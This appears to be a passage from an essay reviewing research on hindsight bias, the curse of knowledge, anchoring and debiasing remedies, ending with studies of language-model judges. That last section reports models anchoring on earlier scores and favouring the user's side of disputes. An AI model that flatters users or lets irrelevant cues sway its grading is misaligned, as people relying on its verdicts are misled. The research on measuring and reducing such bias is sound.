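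In *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing* (1996), Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell went beyond a single warning. They gave people complete information about the bias and tested them repeatedly to see whether practice would help, but the bias did not shrink. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) are more cautious in their overview of the field, *Hindsight Bias*. They write that warnings have had "only limited success", citing the 1996 paper among others, and that some attempts did work, but only with rather artificial trivia questions.

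Warnings have also failed in a legal setting. In a 1995 study by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, which the LessWrong essay *Hindsight bias* describes, people considered whether a city should have guarded against flooding. Of those who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 76% thought precautions were unnecessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood and read an instruction to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found the city negligent, according to a comment on the essay. If the other 24% of the first group would have called the city negligent, knowing about the flood raised that share by 33 percentage points without the instruction and 32 with it, so about 97% of the effect remained.

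Hindsight bias is smaller on average than anchoring. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). An older analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, or a *d* of about 0.35. Both found larger effects for general-knowledge questions, the kind Fischhoff used to test his warning. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that familiarity with the task can change the size of the bias.

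Guilbault and colleagues found that reported hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that used methods to reduce it than in studies that did not. Their comparison groups all these methods together, and researchers may have chosen to test them on tasks where the bias was strong. The result therefore does not show that every warning is useless, but it is consistent with the experiments that tested warnings directly.

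Warnings have worked much better against the effect of repetition than against hindsight bias, perhaps because people can discount a feeling of familiarity. People who know an outcome have no such feeling to discount. The facts that seem to point towards the outcome are real, and often did point towards it beforehand, but less clearly than they seem to afterwards.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

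Researchers now distinguish three components of hindsight bias. People may misremember what they predicted, think the outcome was bound to happen, or think that they or someone else could have known it would. The last two don't always occur together. Someone might think an earthquake was inevitable, given the strain on a fault, and still think nobody could have predicted it. Blank and colleagues cite a study of Leipzig's unsuccessful bid to host the Olympics in which people saw the outcome as both inevitable and unforeseeable.

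Courts usually consider whether harm was foreseeable. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016) opens with an earthquake that killed about 300 people in Italy, six days after a group of scientists and a former government official had assessed the risk. In 2012 a court sentenced them to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later. Hindsight may have influenced the first verdict, but the prosecution also argued that the group had given false reassurance, which would have been a fault even if no earthquake had followed.

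In 1972, when President Nixon was about to visit China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao, and later asked them to recall their estimates. Students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The distortion was greater after three to six months than after two weeks, according to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which uses the study to explain why readers undervalue intelligence reports.

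In one of Fischhoff's general-knowledge experiments, people tried to recall their probability estimates about an hour after making them. Those who had learned the correct answers recalled 53% of their estimates exactly, compared with 66% for those who had not. When people who had learned the answers misremembered an estimate, 72% of the time they recalled giving the correct answer a higher probability than they actually had.

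The warning experiments mostly tested foreseeability. Fischhoff's volunteers had to say what they would have known, and Kamin and Rachlinski's participants had to say what a city should have known. Almost all of the bias remained after the warning in both cases. A warning can do even less about memory, because it cannot restore a forgotten estimate, though it might prompt people to look for a written record. None of these experiments asked warned participants whether the outcome had been bound to happen, so they don't show whether warnings affect the sense of inevitability. A sense of inevitability is also the hardest component to call an error, because outcomes are some evidence of their causes.

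### Traders who know too much

Economists often assume that a better-informed person can work out what a less-informed one would think, and can use this in a negotiation. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber tested the assumption in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), the paper that gave the curse its name. They had one group of people forecast the earnings of real companies from past financial data. Other people then saw the same data and the actual earnings, and predicted the first group's forecasts. Their predictions were too close to the actual earnings.

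The researchers also had informed people trade assets. Each asset paid the average forecast of the first group, who were uninformed, so traders who let the actual earnings influence their prices stood to lose money.

Market prices were still biased towards the actual earnings, but only about half as much as people's individual predictions, apparently because the traders with the smallest errors traded the most. The smaller bias in prices doesn't show that trading corrected any individual's bias. Someone who advises a friend without others' input has no better-calibrated traders to offset their error.

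Because of the curse of knowledge, these traders predicted the forecasts worse than they would have if they had never seen the earnings. In standard economic theory, extra information can't make a trader do worse, because the trader can always ignore it.

### Tappers, listeners and later tests

The best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half the songs. Listeners recognised three out of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads as they tapped, and found it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks.

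Newton never published the experiment in a journal, and most accounts of it come from popular books. Related experiments support its conclusion, though the errors were smaller. Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues (2005) had people send each other statements that were either sarcastic or serious. Senders expected the recipient to recognise the tone about 78% of the time, whether they used e-mail or their voice. Recipients recognised it 73% of the time by voice but 56% by e-mail, barely better than guessing. The senders seem to have heard their intended tone in the written words.

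Another much-cited effect has turned out smaller in replications. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) told people about a girl who puts her violin in one container and leaves the room. Her sister then moves it to another. People were asked where the girl would look when she came back. Those who knew where the violin had gone thought she was more likely to look there than those who didn't, provided it was a plausible place for her to look, although she couldn't know that it had moved. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the experiment seven times with large samples. They found an effect in the same direction but less than half the size, and calculated that the original study would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small.

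The story in the violin task makes clear what the girl knows and what she doesn't, whereas tappers and e-mail senders have to work out for themselves what their audience is missing. This may be why tappers and senders make larger errors, although the tasks also differ in many other ways.

In 1999, Pamela Hinds studied how well people predict the time beginners need to learn a task. Experts predicted this less accurately than people with moderate experience, and underestimated the difficulty. Methods designed to reduce the underestimation did not help them. Like Fischhoff's volunteers, the experts could not easily recover what they had thought before they knew.

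### Protecting someone who knows less

An adviser who knows an investment is bad and wants to protect a client from a salesman's pitch has to predict which parts of the pitch will persuade the client. Knowing the truth makes this harder. A chart may seem so obviously misleading that the adviser doesn't mention it, or thinks a few words about it are enough, as the tappers thought their taps were enough. An AI debater that knows the right answer could make the same mistake if it shares the bias.

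The adviser may also make the opposite error. Because of the bias blind spot, the adviser may see the client as much easier to influence than the adviser is, and spend time warning about tricks that would not have worked. The curse of knowledge and the bias blind spot might sometimes cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so reliably, and the adviser cannot tell by introspection which error is larger.

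Asking the adviser to imagine the client's point of view may not improve the adviser's predictions. In 25 experiments, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley (2018) asked people to adopt another person's perspective before predicting that person's thoughts, feelings or preferences. People relied less on their own views, but the guesses they used instead were no more accurate overall, and sometimes people became more confident in their predictions.

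More direct information about what the other person sees can help. In *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, Wu, Shimojo and colleagues asked some people to decide whether blurred photographs contained a human figure. Others, who had seen the photographs unblurred, estimated how many of the first group had answered correctly. Their estimates were more accurate when they were shown where the first group had looked. An adviser could similarly ask the client to explain the pitch in their own words, to learn what the client found convincing.

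## Remedies other than warnings

Fischhoff's detailed description of hindsight bias did not make his volunteers any less biased. They still lacked the facts they had stopped thinking of once they saw the answer, and had no record of what they had thought before. Measures that provide this kind of information have generally worked better than warnings, although the evidence for some is thin.

### Considering the opposite

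Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both tend to find fault with studies of whether it deters murder when the results go against their side. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried two instructions against this kind of bias. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The second instruction corrected people's judgments more than the first, and it did so again in an experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

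Asking people to be fair, like warning them, doesn't tell them how to remove a bias, and most people already think they are being fair. Asking them to imagine the opposite result gives them something specific to do.

The selective accessibility theory predicts that this should work for anchors too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the prediction on 44 car mechanics and 16 car dealers, most with more than ten years in the business. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett, said that his girlfriend had dented it and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some participants that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and others about 5,000, and asked whether this was too high or too low. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would buy it for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500.

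Half of the men then estimated the car's value. Those who had heard the high figure gave an average of 3,563 marks, and those who had heard the low one gave 2,520. The other half first heard that a friend of the experimenter thought the figure was wrong, and had to give reasons against it. Their averages were 3,130 and 2,783 marks, respectively. The difference between high and low anchors fell from 1,043 marks to 347, so a third of the effect remained.

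Each average comes from only 15 men, so the true share could be quite different. The men who were asked for reasons also heard the friend's opinion, which is some evidence that the figure was wrong, while the other men did not. Mussweiler and colleagues thought it unlikely that the question only let the men contradict a customer without being rude, because it also raised estimates after the low figure, and a customer would not be offended to hear that his car is worth more than he thought.

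Their second experiment avoided both problems by using numbers that students believed were random. The 31 students judged whether Chancellor Kohl's chance of winning the next German election was above or below an anchor of 20% or 80%, then estimated it. They also answered similar questions about Oskar Lafontaine's chance of winning his party's nomination. Some first listed three reasons why these things would happen, some listed three reasons why they wouldn't, and some listed none. Listing reasons moved estimates by about half a standard deviation in the direction the reasons supported, regardless of the anchor.

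Reasons against an anchor therefore seem to offset its effect, and can overcorrect for it. Without reasons, estimates after the high anchor were 0.76 standard deviations above those after the low one. When students argued against the anchor they had seen, estimates after the high anchor were 0.38 standard deviations below those after the low one. Only about ten students listed each kind of reason, but the reversal still matters. Mussweiler and colleagues argue that considering the opposite is easier than ordinary correction because people don't need to know the direction or size of the bias. But they accept that it can distort a judgment that was already accurate.

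Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, tested a more balanced version with 194 neuropsychologists. Some read a case history and estimated the probability of three diagnoses. Others were told that a particular diagnosis was correct and gave the estimates they would have made without knowing it. The researchers also asked some participants for one reason why each diagnosis might be correct. Because this included the correct diagnosis, the exercise pushed them less in any one direction. Fewer of the informed neuropsychologists showed hindsight bias when they gave these reasons, though some still did.

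Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review of research on hindsight bias, also recommend thinking of other explanations for an outcome, because people tend to settle on a single one.

### When people run out of reasons

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested whether listing more reasons helps more, using Fischhoff's story about the British and the Gurkhas. In their second experiment, 79 students read the story, and most were also told who had won. Of those told, some listed two ways the other side could have won, and others tried to list ten. All the students then gave the probability they would have assigned to one side's victory if they hadn't known the result.

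| What students knew and did | Probability given to the reported winner | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48.3% | – |
| Knew, listed nothing | 58.2% | 1 |
| Knew, listed two alternatives | 54.3% | 0.61 |
| Knew, tried to list ten | 68.0% | 1.99 |

Trying to list ten alternatives doubled the bias. The result for two alternatives was inconclusive. With about 20 students in each group, it did not differ significantly from either the full bias or no bias.

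Students asked for ten alternatives produced almost nine on average, so they had far more counterarguments in mind than the others, but they also found the task much harder. Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many ways the war could have gone differently. People make the same kind of inference, but from ease, when they trust a sentence because it is easy to read.

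Two related papers support this explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people tried to list 12 ways that a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. Their hindsight bias grew, unless they blamed the difficulty on their own ignorance of the subject. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, contracting the brow muscles while considering other outcomes also made the real outcome seem more likely.

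The mechanics did not have to give a set number of reasons. Those who gave more reasons against the high price tended to value the car lower, although the correlation was weak. The practical advice is to ask for one or two reasons and let people stop when they run out.

Considering the opposite has other limits. In most of these experiments, the researcher identified the claim and required people to argue against it. Fischhoff's warning only suggested this, which was not enough. People also need to know enough about a claim to think of reasons against it, so the method would not work for much of the trivia used in experiments on repetition. Thinking of other causes for the warehouse fire did not help Johnson and Seifert's readers.

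### Recording an estimate, and withholding the facts

If someone in the library example writes down 22,000 before seeing the anchor and guesses 30,000 afterwards, they can see how far their estimate moved. A recorded estimate works roughly like a control group in an experiment. It is especially useful against hindsight bias, because people can check the record instead of relying on memory.

A written record of an early estimate can show that the estimate changed, but not why. Someone who raises their estimate after seeing a listing price may have learned something about the house or may only have followed the number. People may also stick to a written answer because it is theirs, as many of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students seem to have done with the disease problem, so an early estimate could make them too slow to accept good evidence.

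Withholding the influence avoids these problems. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) showed why this matters in forensic science. They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had matched in a real case years earlier. A colleague told the experts that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and asked them to ignore that information. Three of the five said the prints came from different people, one said there was too little information to decide, and one gave the same answer as before.

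Four reversals out of five is unlikely to be ordinary inconsistency, because examiners in a 2012 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues repeated about nine in ten of their earlier matches. Five experts is still a very small sample.

Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) found a similar problem in DNA analysis. In a rape case in the US state of Georgia, analysts who knew that another suspect had testified against a man concluded that his DNA could be in a mixed sample. Dror and Hampikian gave the sample data to 17 other analysts without this information. Twelve said the man could not have contributed, four said the evidence was inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts. The other 16 might have disagreed for other reasons, such as their laboratory's rules for interpreting mixtures.

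Linear sequential unmasking, a procedure Dror and others proposed in 2015, combines withholding information with recording the examiner's initial analysis. An examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may revise the analysis afterwards, but the original notes stay on file. Someone else, who sees all the case information, has to decide which facts the examiner needs and when.

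Withholding information depends on knowing in advance what is irrelevant, which is easy to judge for a heckler's shout but not for a listing price. Withholding also fails when the person who decides whether to exclude a fact must later ignore it, as when a judge rules on evidence in a trial without a jury.

### Training

Warnings and prompts apply to one judgment at a time. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues tried to improve people's judgments in general with a single training session. A US intelligence research agency funded the work. People in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The video defined three biases, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations or anchors. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour or cleared their employer of a crime, and faced decisions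 designed to bring out the biases. After each level, they learned how biased they had been and practised on new problems.

One experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks) and the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances. The other covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that others think as one does. The table gives the reduction in bias scores as *d*, measured immediately after training and again 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second.

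| Bias | Game, immediately | Game, later | Video, immediately | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

These gains are large for a single session, and they lasted, but they were measured by comparing people's scores before and after training, without an untrained group. Some of the improvement may come from taking a similar test again or knowing what the test was about. Random assignment to the game or the video addresses this problem for confirmation bias and the bias blind spot, because the game did better than the video on both. For anchoring, the two did equally well, so the experiment provides no controlled evidence that either reduced it. The anchoring test was also among the least reliable of the six.

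After the first experiment, people who had watched the video were better at recognising and distinguishing the three biases than people who had played the game, but they were also more biased. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that practice and personal feedback made the game more effective at reducing bias, although they can't identify the exact cause.

Bias also fell on problems that the game had not taught. The game taught three forms of confirmation bias, and the test covered six. On the three untaught forms, bias fell by a *d* of 0.79 immediately and was still 0.65 lower eight weeks later. On the taught forms, the reductions were 0.78 and 0.24. The improvement lasted better on the untaught forms, which is odd and is another reason to want an untrained comparison group.

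Laboratory participants, however, know they are being tested. *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) measured bias when people had no reason to expect a test. Business students at HEC Paris played the game on confirmation bias and, in an apparently unrelated class, worked on a case about a car racing team. They had to decide whether to enter a race despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after engineers had worried about the cold. One chart showed the engine failures, but only students who compared it with a chart of the races without failures could see that the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's temperature.

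Of the 182 students who had played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. That is a relative reduction of about 19%, though the paper's abstract gives 29%. If withdrawing was the right choice for everyone, players still made the error about 81% as often as non-players.

The students chose their own training dates, so the groups might have differed from the start. Sellier and colleagues checked by comparing only students who trained within a few days of the case, who were probably more alike. The benefit was larger in these comparisons, although the smallest had just 50 students. The effect may also have faded. Among students who had trained six to seven weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, a rate not significantly different from that of either the recently trained or the untrained students.

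Training in general seems to do less than these experiments suggest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average improvement was a *g* of 0.26, so a randomly chosen trained student would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having a high or unclear risk of bias in its methods, and concluded that nobody yet knows how far the gains carry over to real decisions.

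### Checklists and averaging

Checklists help people who know what to do but may forget. In a 2009 study by Alex Haynes and colleagues, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a safety checklist, although a later study of hospitals in Ontario found no significant reduction. Most steps on such a list, such as confirming the patient's identity, are easy to verify, but it is hard for people to check whether they have ignored an anchor, because they may sincerely believe they have when it is still biasing them.

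Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2011) wrote a checklist for executives who review other people's proposals. Among other things, it asks where the numbers came from and whether the team considered alternatives. The bias blind spot is a good reason to have someone else do the checking, but they did not test the checklist in an experiment. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested a similar habit by teaching medical students to keep looking after finding a first diagnosis. These students made about as many errors as students who weren't taught this.

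Averaging several people's answers removes errors that differ between them. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the middle guess of 787 people at a country fair was within 1% of the weight of an ox. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If each judge's answer has the same bias *b* and a random error with standard deviation *s*, and the random errors are independent, the average of *n* judges has an expected squared error of:

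*b*² + *s*² ÷ *n*

Suppose the library in the earlier example holds 20,000 books, and that warned judges still overestimate by 6,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is about 20,900 books for one judge, 7,200 for the average of 25 judges and 6,300 for the average of 100. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 6,000. The average of 100 also looks precise, which might make people trust it more than they should.

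Averaging several judges' estimates can reduce anchoring if the judges see different anchors, since high and low anchors shift estimates in opposite directions. The shifts would cancel exactly only if they were equal in size. Judges should also answer before they talk to each other, because discussion can spread one person's anchor to the rest.

Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) averaged two estimates from each person. People made an estimate, assumed it was wrong, thought of reasons why, and estimated again. The average was more accurate than the first estimate, and the improvement was larger than when people simply estimated twice. This method combines averaging with considering the opposite, but the experimenters did not give people an anchor before they estimated.

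### Which remedies can wait until the argument

After a listener has been influenced, an opponent or adviser can still ask them for reasons against a figure or offer a replacement for a retracted fact. Recording an estimate and withholding information work only if someone arranges them beforehand. The shares in the table come from different tasks and often from small groups, so small differences between them mean little.

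| Remedy | What it supplies | Tested on | Share of the effect remaining | When it must happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Facts the influence kept out of mind | Anchoring, hindsight bias, reading of evidence | 0.33 for anchoring; for hindsight, 0.61 with two reasons and 1.99 with ten | During the argument |
| Replacement fact | A new cause to fill the gap | Continued influence | 0.44 | During the argument |
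| Recorded estimate | The person's answer without the influence | Little direct testing | Unknown | Beforehand |
| Withholding information | Nothing to correct | Fingerprint and DNA analysis | None, if nothing leaks | Beforehand |
| Training | Practice and feedback | Anchoring, confirmation bias, bias blind spot | About 0.65 to 0.8 of the bias score after two or three months, without an untrained group; 0.81 in the racing case | Beforehand |
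| Checklist | A reminder to check | Surgery; little testing on bias | Unknown | Beforehand |
| Averaging | Other people's independent errors | Estimates of quantities | All of any shared bias | Beforehand, to keep the answers independent |

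## Language models as judges when the bias is named

A human judge cannot forget a fact after learning it, so withholding it works only if done beforehand. A language model can answer the same question again in a new conversation that omits the fact, with no memory of its first answer. Researchers can therefore measure the bias in a single judgment by a model, whereas with people they usually have to compare groups.

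Language models now grade much of other models' work. Developers use "judge" models to score answers, filter content, decide whether a draft needs another revision and supply preferences for training new models. Human graders are slower and cost more. Naming a bias in the judge's prompt is like warning a person about it, and several recent papers test whether it helps.

### Old scores in the judge's prompt

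When a system revises a draft several times, the score from one round often stays in the prompt for the next. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the old score shifts the new one towards it. They asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from between 0 and 3.99, regardless of the text's quality, but did not tell the judge this.

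Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points, and its pass rate fell by 14 percentage points. Model size did not predict the effect. Among three Llama models, the smallest model's scores changed most (*d* = 0.71), and the other two models' scores hardly changed.

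A judge that believes an old score is genuine has some reason to follow it, as an estate agent has some reason to follow a listing price. But a genuine 1.0 should then lower the new score more than a genuine 3.9, and GPT-4.1 did not show this difference in a closer test on one piece of creative writing. Without an old score, it gave the text a 5 with a probability of about 93%. With one, it almost always gave a 4, whether the old score was 1.0 or 3.9. Mock jurors, by contrast, awarded more as the plaintiff's demand rose. GPT-4.1 may have been reacting more to being told that the text had failed before than to the number. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the prompt with the old score also contained the attempt number.

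Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies on a single summary, again with GPT-4.1. One prompt told the judge to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. The other told it to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers, which "MUST NOT influence your judgment".

| Prompt | Average score without old score | Average score with old score | Effect of old score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
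| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The share of the old score's effect that remains after the warning depends on the control group. About half remains if we compare the warned score of 4.04 with the plain control of 4.25. But the warning also raised the score by a quarter of a point when there was no old score to ignore. Compared with a control that had the same warning, the share is 1.07, so the warning did not reduce the overall effect of showing an old score. It did stop the size of the old score from mattering. Each extra point on the old score raised the new one by 0.27 points under the plain prompt and by nothing under the warning. These results come from one text, so they are a poor guide to other tasks.

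The same warning worked better on real messages. A messaging company had 441 messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. For the 219 that an earlier classifier had got right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label as if it were the previous verdict. Without the warning, this reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label. The margin of error on the difference between the two conditions is about 5 points either way, so some effect may have remained. On the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong, showing the wrong label reduced the share that GPT-4.1 corrected from 21.6% to 11.3%. With the warning, the share fell from 29.7% to 22.5%, so about 70% of the drop remained, although GPT-4.1 corrected more errors in both conditions.

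### Instructions to ignore a hint

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI models forecasting questions from a prediction game, such as what the temperature would be in Ottawa at one o'clock on a Sunday. The prompt included a relevant fact and, in 12 of the questions, an expert's prediction that was either low or high. The answers followed the expert's prediction. On two questions, GPT-4's average answers after the high and low predictions differed by exactly as much as the predictions did, which suggests that the model repeated the expert's number.

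They then told the models that the hint contained an expert's answer and asked them to ignore it. For each question, the remaining share of the effect is the gap between high and low answers with this instruction, divided by the gap without it. The median share is about 1.0 for both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the instruction typically left the gap about the same. Asking the models to reason step by step or reflect on their answers did not help noticeably either.

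Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once helped on eight of the 12 questions. On these, one prediction was above and the other below its unanchored answer, the one it gave without seeing any expert's prediction. With both predictions shown, its answers returned almost exactly to the unanchored ones. On the other four questions, both predictions were on the same side of the unanchored answer, and GPT-4's answers stayed well away from it. Users can't tell which kind of question they are facing unless they already have the unanchored answer, in which case they don't need the second prediction.

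Across the whole experiment, which also included questions with factual hints instead of expert predictions, GPT-4's answers moved by about 0.45 points for each point of difference between the hints, compared with 0.61 for people in an earlier study. The models were also far more consistent than people. When asked the same question 30 times, GPT-4 and GPT-4o often gave the same number every time, so averaging repeated answers from such a model would remove almost none of the bias.

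Telling a model to ignore something can also make it overcorrect. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, described 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates about washing up, and told the model which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by an average of 9.3 on a log-odds scale where 0 means no favouritism. When the prompt told it not to be biased towards the user, the average fell to −5.9, meaning it favoured the other side about 0.6 times as strongly. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B barely responded to any of the instructions.

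In their other experiment, both models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without mention of race and gender. Telling the models to ignore these details reduced some of the average differences between groups, but it moved individual decisions further from what the same model decided when the prompt omitted the details. For GPT-4.1, the typical distance rose from 3.9 to 4.6, and to 9.2 when the prompt asked what it would have decided had it not known them. Fischhoff's volunteers also struggled to answer as if they didn't know something, but their answers stayed too close to what they knew.

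### Where the anchor enters the network

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) measured anchoring in 11 models on 100 questions. Some questions asked the model to compare a quantity with an anchor and then estimate it. Others began with an unrelated sentence containing a number, such as the one shown on a slot machine. By the paper's criteria, between 22% and 61% of questions showed anchoring, depending on the model. The two models that reason at length before answering were the least affected, and unrelated numbers generally had less influence than anchors in a comparison.

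They then used activation patching to trace the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which processes text in 32 layers. In this method, researchers disrupt the model's input, then restore its original internal activity for one word at one layer at a time. If restoring a spot brings back the original answer, that spot matters to the answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the first half of the layers, and usually less than the words naming the subject of the question.

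Huang and colleagues call the anchoring shallow and suggest that later information can dilute it. Their evidence is thin, since the tracing covers ten questions in one small model, and an influence that enters early is not necessarily easy to remove. The share of anchored questions rose slightly, from 34.7% to 36.8%, when the model was told to think carefully and cautiously, and to 38.4% when it was allowed to revise its answer. The share fell to 24.7% when the model set out its own standard for an answer before giving one, but this method had no overall effect on Qwen2.5-7B. The instruction to be careful did not mention anchors, so it resembles the vague requests for effort that also failed with people.

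### Naming the bias and asking for a second look

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, compared four ways of running a judge that picks the better of two answers. One used a plain prompt, and another named and described the bias in advance. In the other two, the judge reconsidered its verdict after reading a critique, written either by a small external model trained to detect bias or by the judge itself. They tested three models on seven biases, including preferences for longer answers and for answers that cite authorities, with 500 examples of each bias. To test the authority bias, they added invented citations only to the wrong answers.

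The table gives the percentage of cases in which the judge chose the correct answer.

| Judge and bias | Plain prompt | Bias named | External critic | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, authority | 71.2 | 82.8 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B, authority | 51.0 | 74.8 | 61.8 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
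| gpt-oss-120b, length | 95.0 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B, length | 76.4 | 75.4 | 89.4 | 91.6 |

Naming the bias in advance was the best method against false authority in all three models. It did almost nothing against length bias, where self-critique helped Gemma by 15 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that a general warning is enough when the judge can discount a cue such as a citation before forming a view, but not when the bias depends on the content of the answers.

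Naming the bias improved the result in 13 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, left it unchanged in one and made it slightly worse in seven, so the abstract's phrase "consistent improvements" is generous. Self-critique improved the result in 20.

Self-critique was oddly weak against authority bias. Claude Opus 4.6 chose wrongly in 106 cases under the plain prompt. Naming the bias beforehand corrected 62 of them, and self-critique corrected 28. The model often wrote in its critique that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased. Presenting the verdict as another model's work changed the results by less than one percentage point, so the model does not seem to have been defending its own decision.

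These gains may overstate how much judgment improved. In the tests of authority, confident phrasing and elaborate formatting, only the wrong answer carried the persuasive feature. A judge that always voted against the answer with citations would have scored 100%, so the results don't show whether a judge evaluated citations properly or had learned to distrust them, even though honest answers also cite sources. To detect the kind of overcorrection Petty and colleagues found, researchers would need to put the citations on the correct answer in half of the cases. The experiment also had no condition without the persuasive features, so nobody can calculate how much of their effect remained after the warning.

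### Five estimates instead of one

Averaging two estimates from the same person improves accuracy. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether language models also benefit from giving several estimates. The prompt asked for either one number or five numbers with weights, which Jhang combined into a weighted average. The tests covered five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and ran one of the five at two settings for how long it reasons. Before collecting the main data, Jhang published 45 predictions about possible biases and the effects of the answer format.

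Only 11 of the 45 tests gave results that passed the planned checks, and only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had decided would matter. In that test, the model was told that an event had happened and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates increased its error by 10.7 percentage points, probably because a spread of estimates can only lower the average when the right answer is at the top of the scale. The same request reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

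For anchoring, Jhang set anchors 1.5 times above and below the true value and said they came from either a random number generator or a reliable source. For the random numbers, an index of 1 means that the estimate moved as far as the anchor, and 0 means that it did not move. Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 when it gave five estimates instead of one, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. The GPT and Claude models' estimates barely moved even when they gave only one. GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers, so the anchors had little effect on it.

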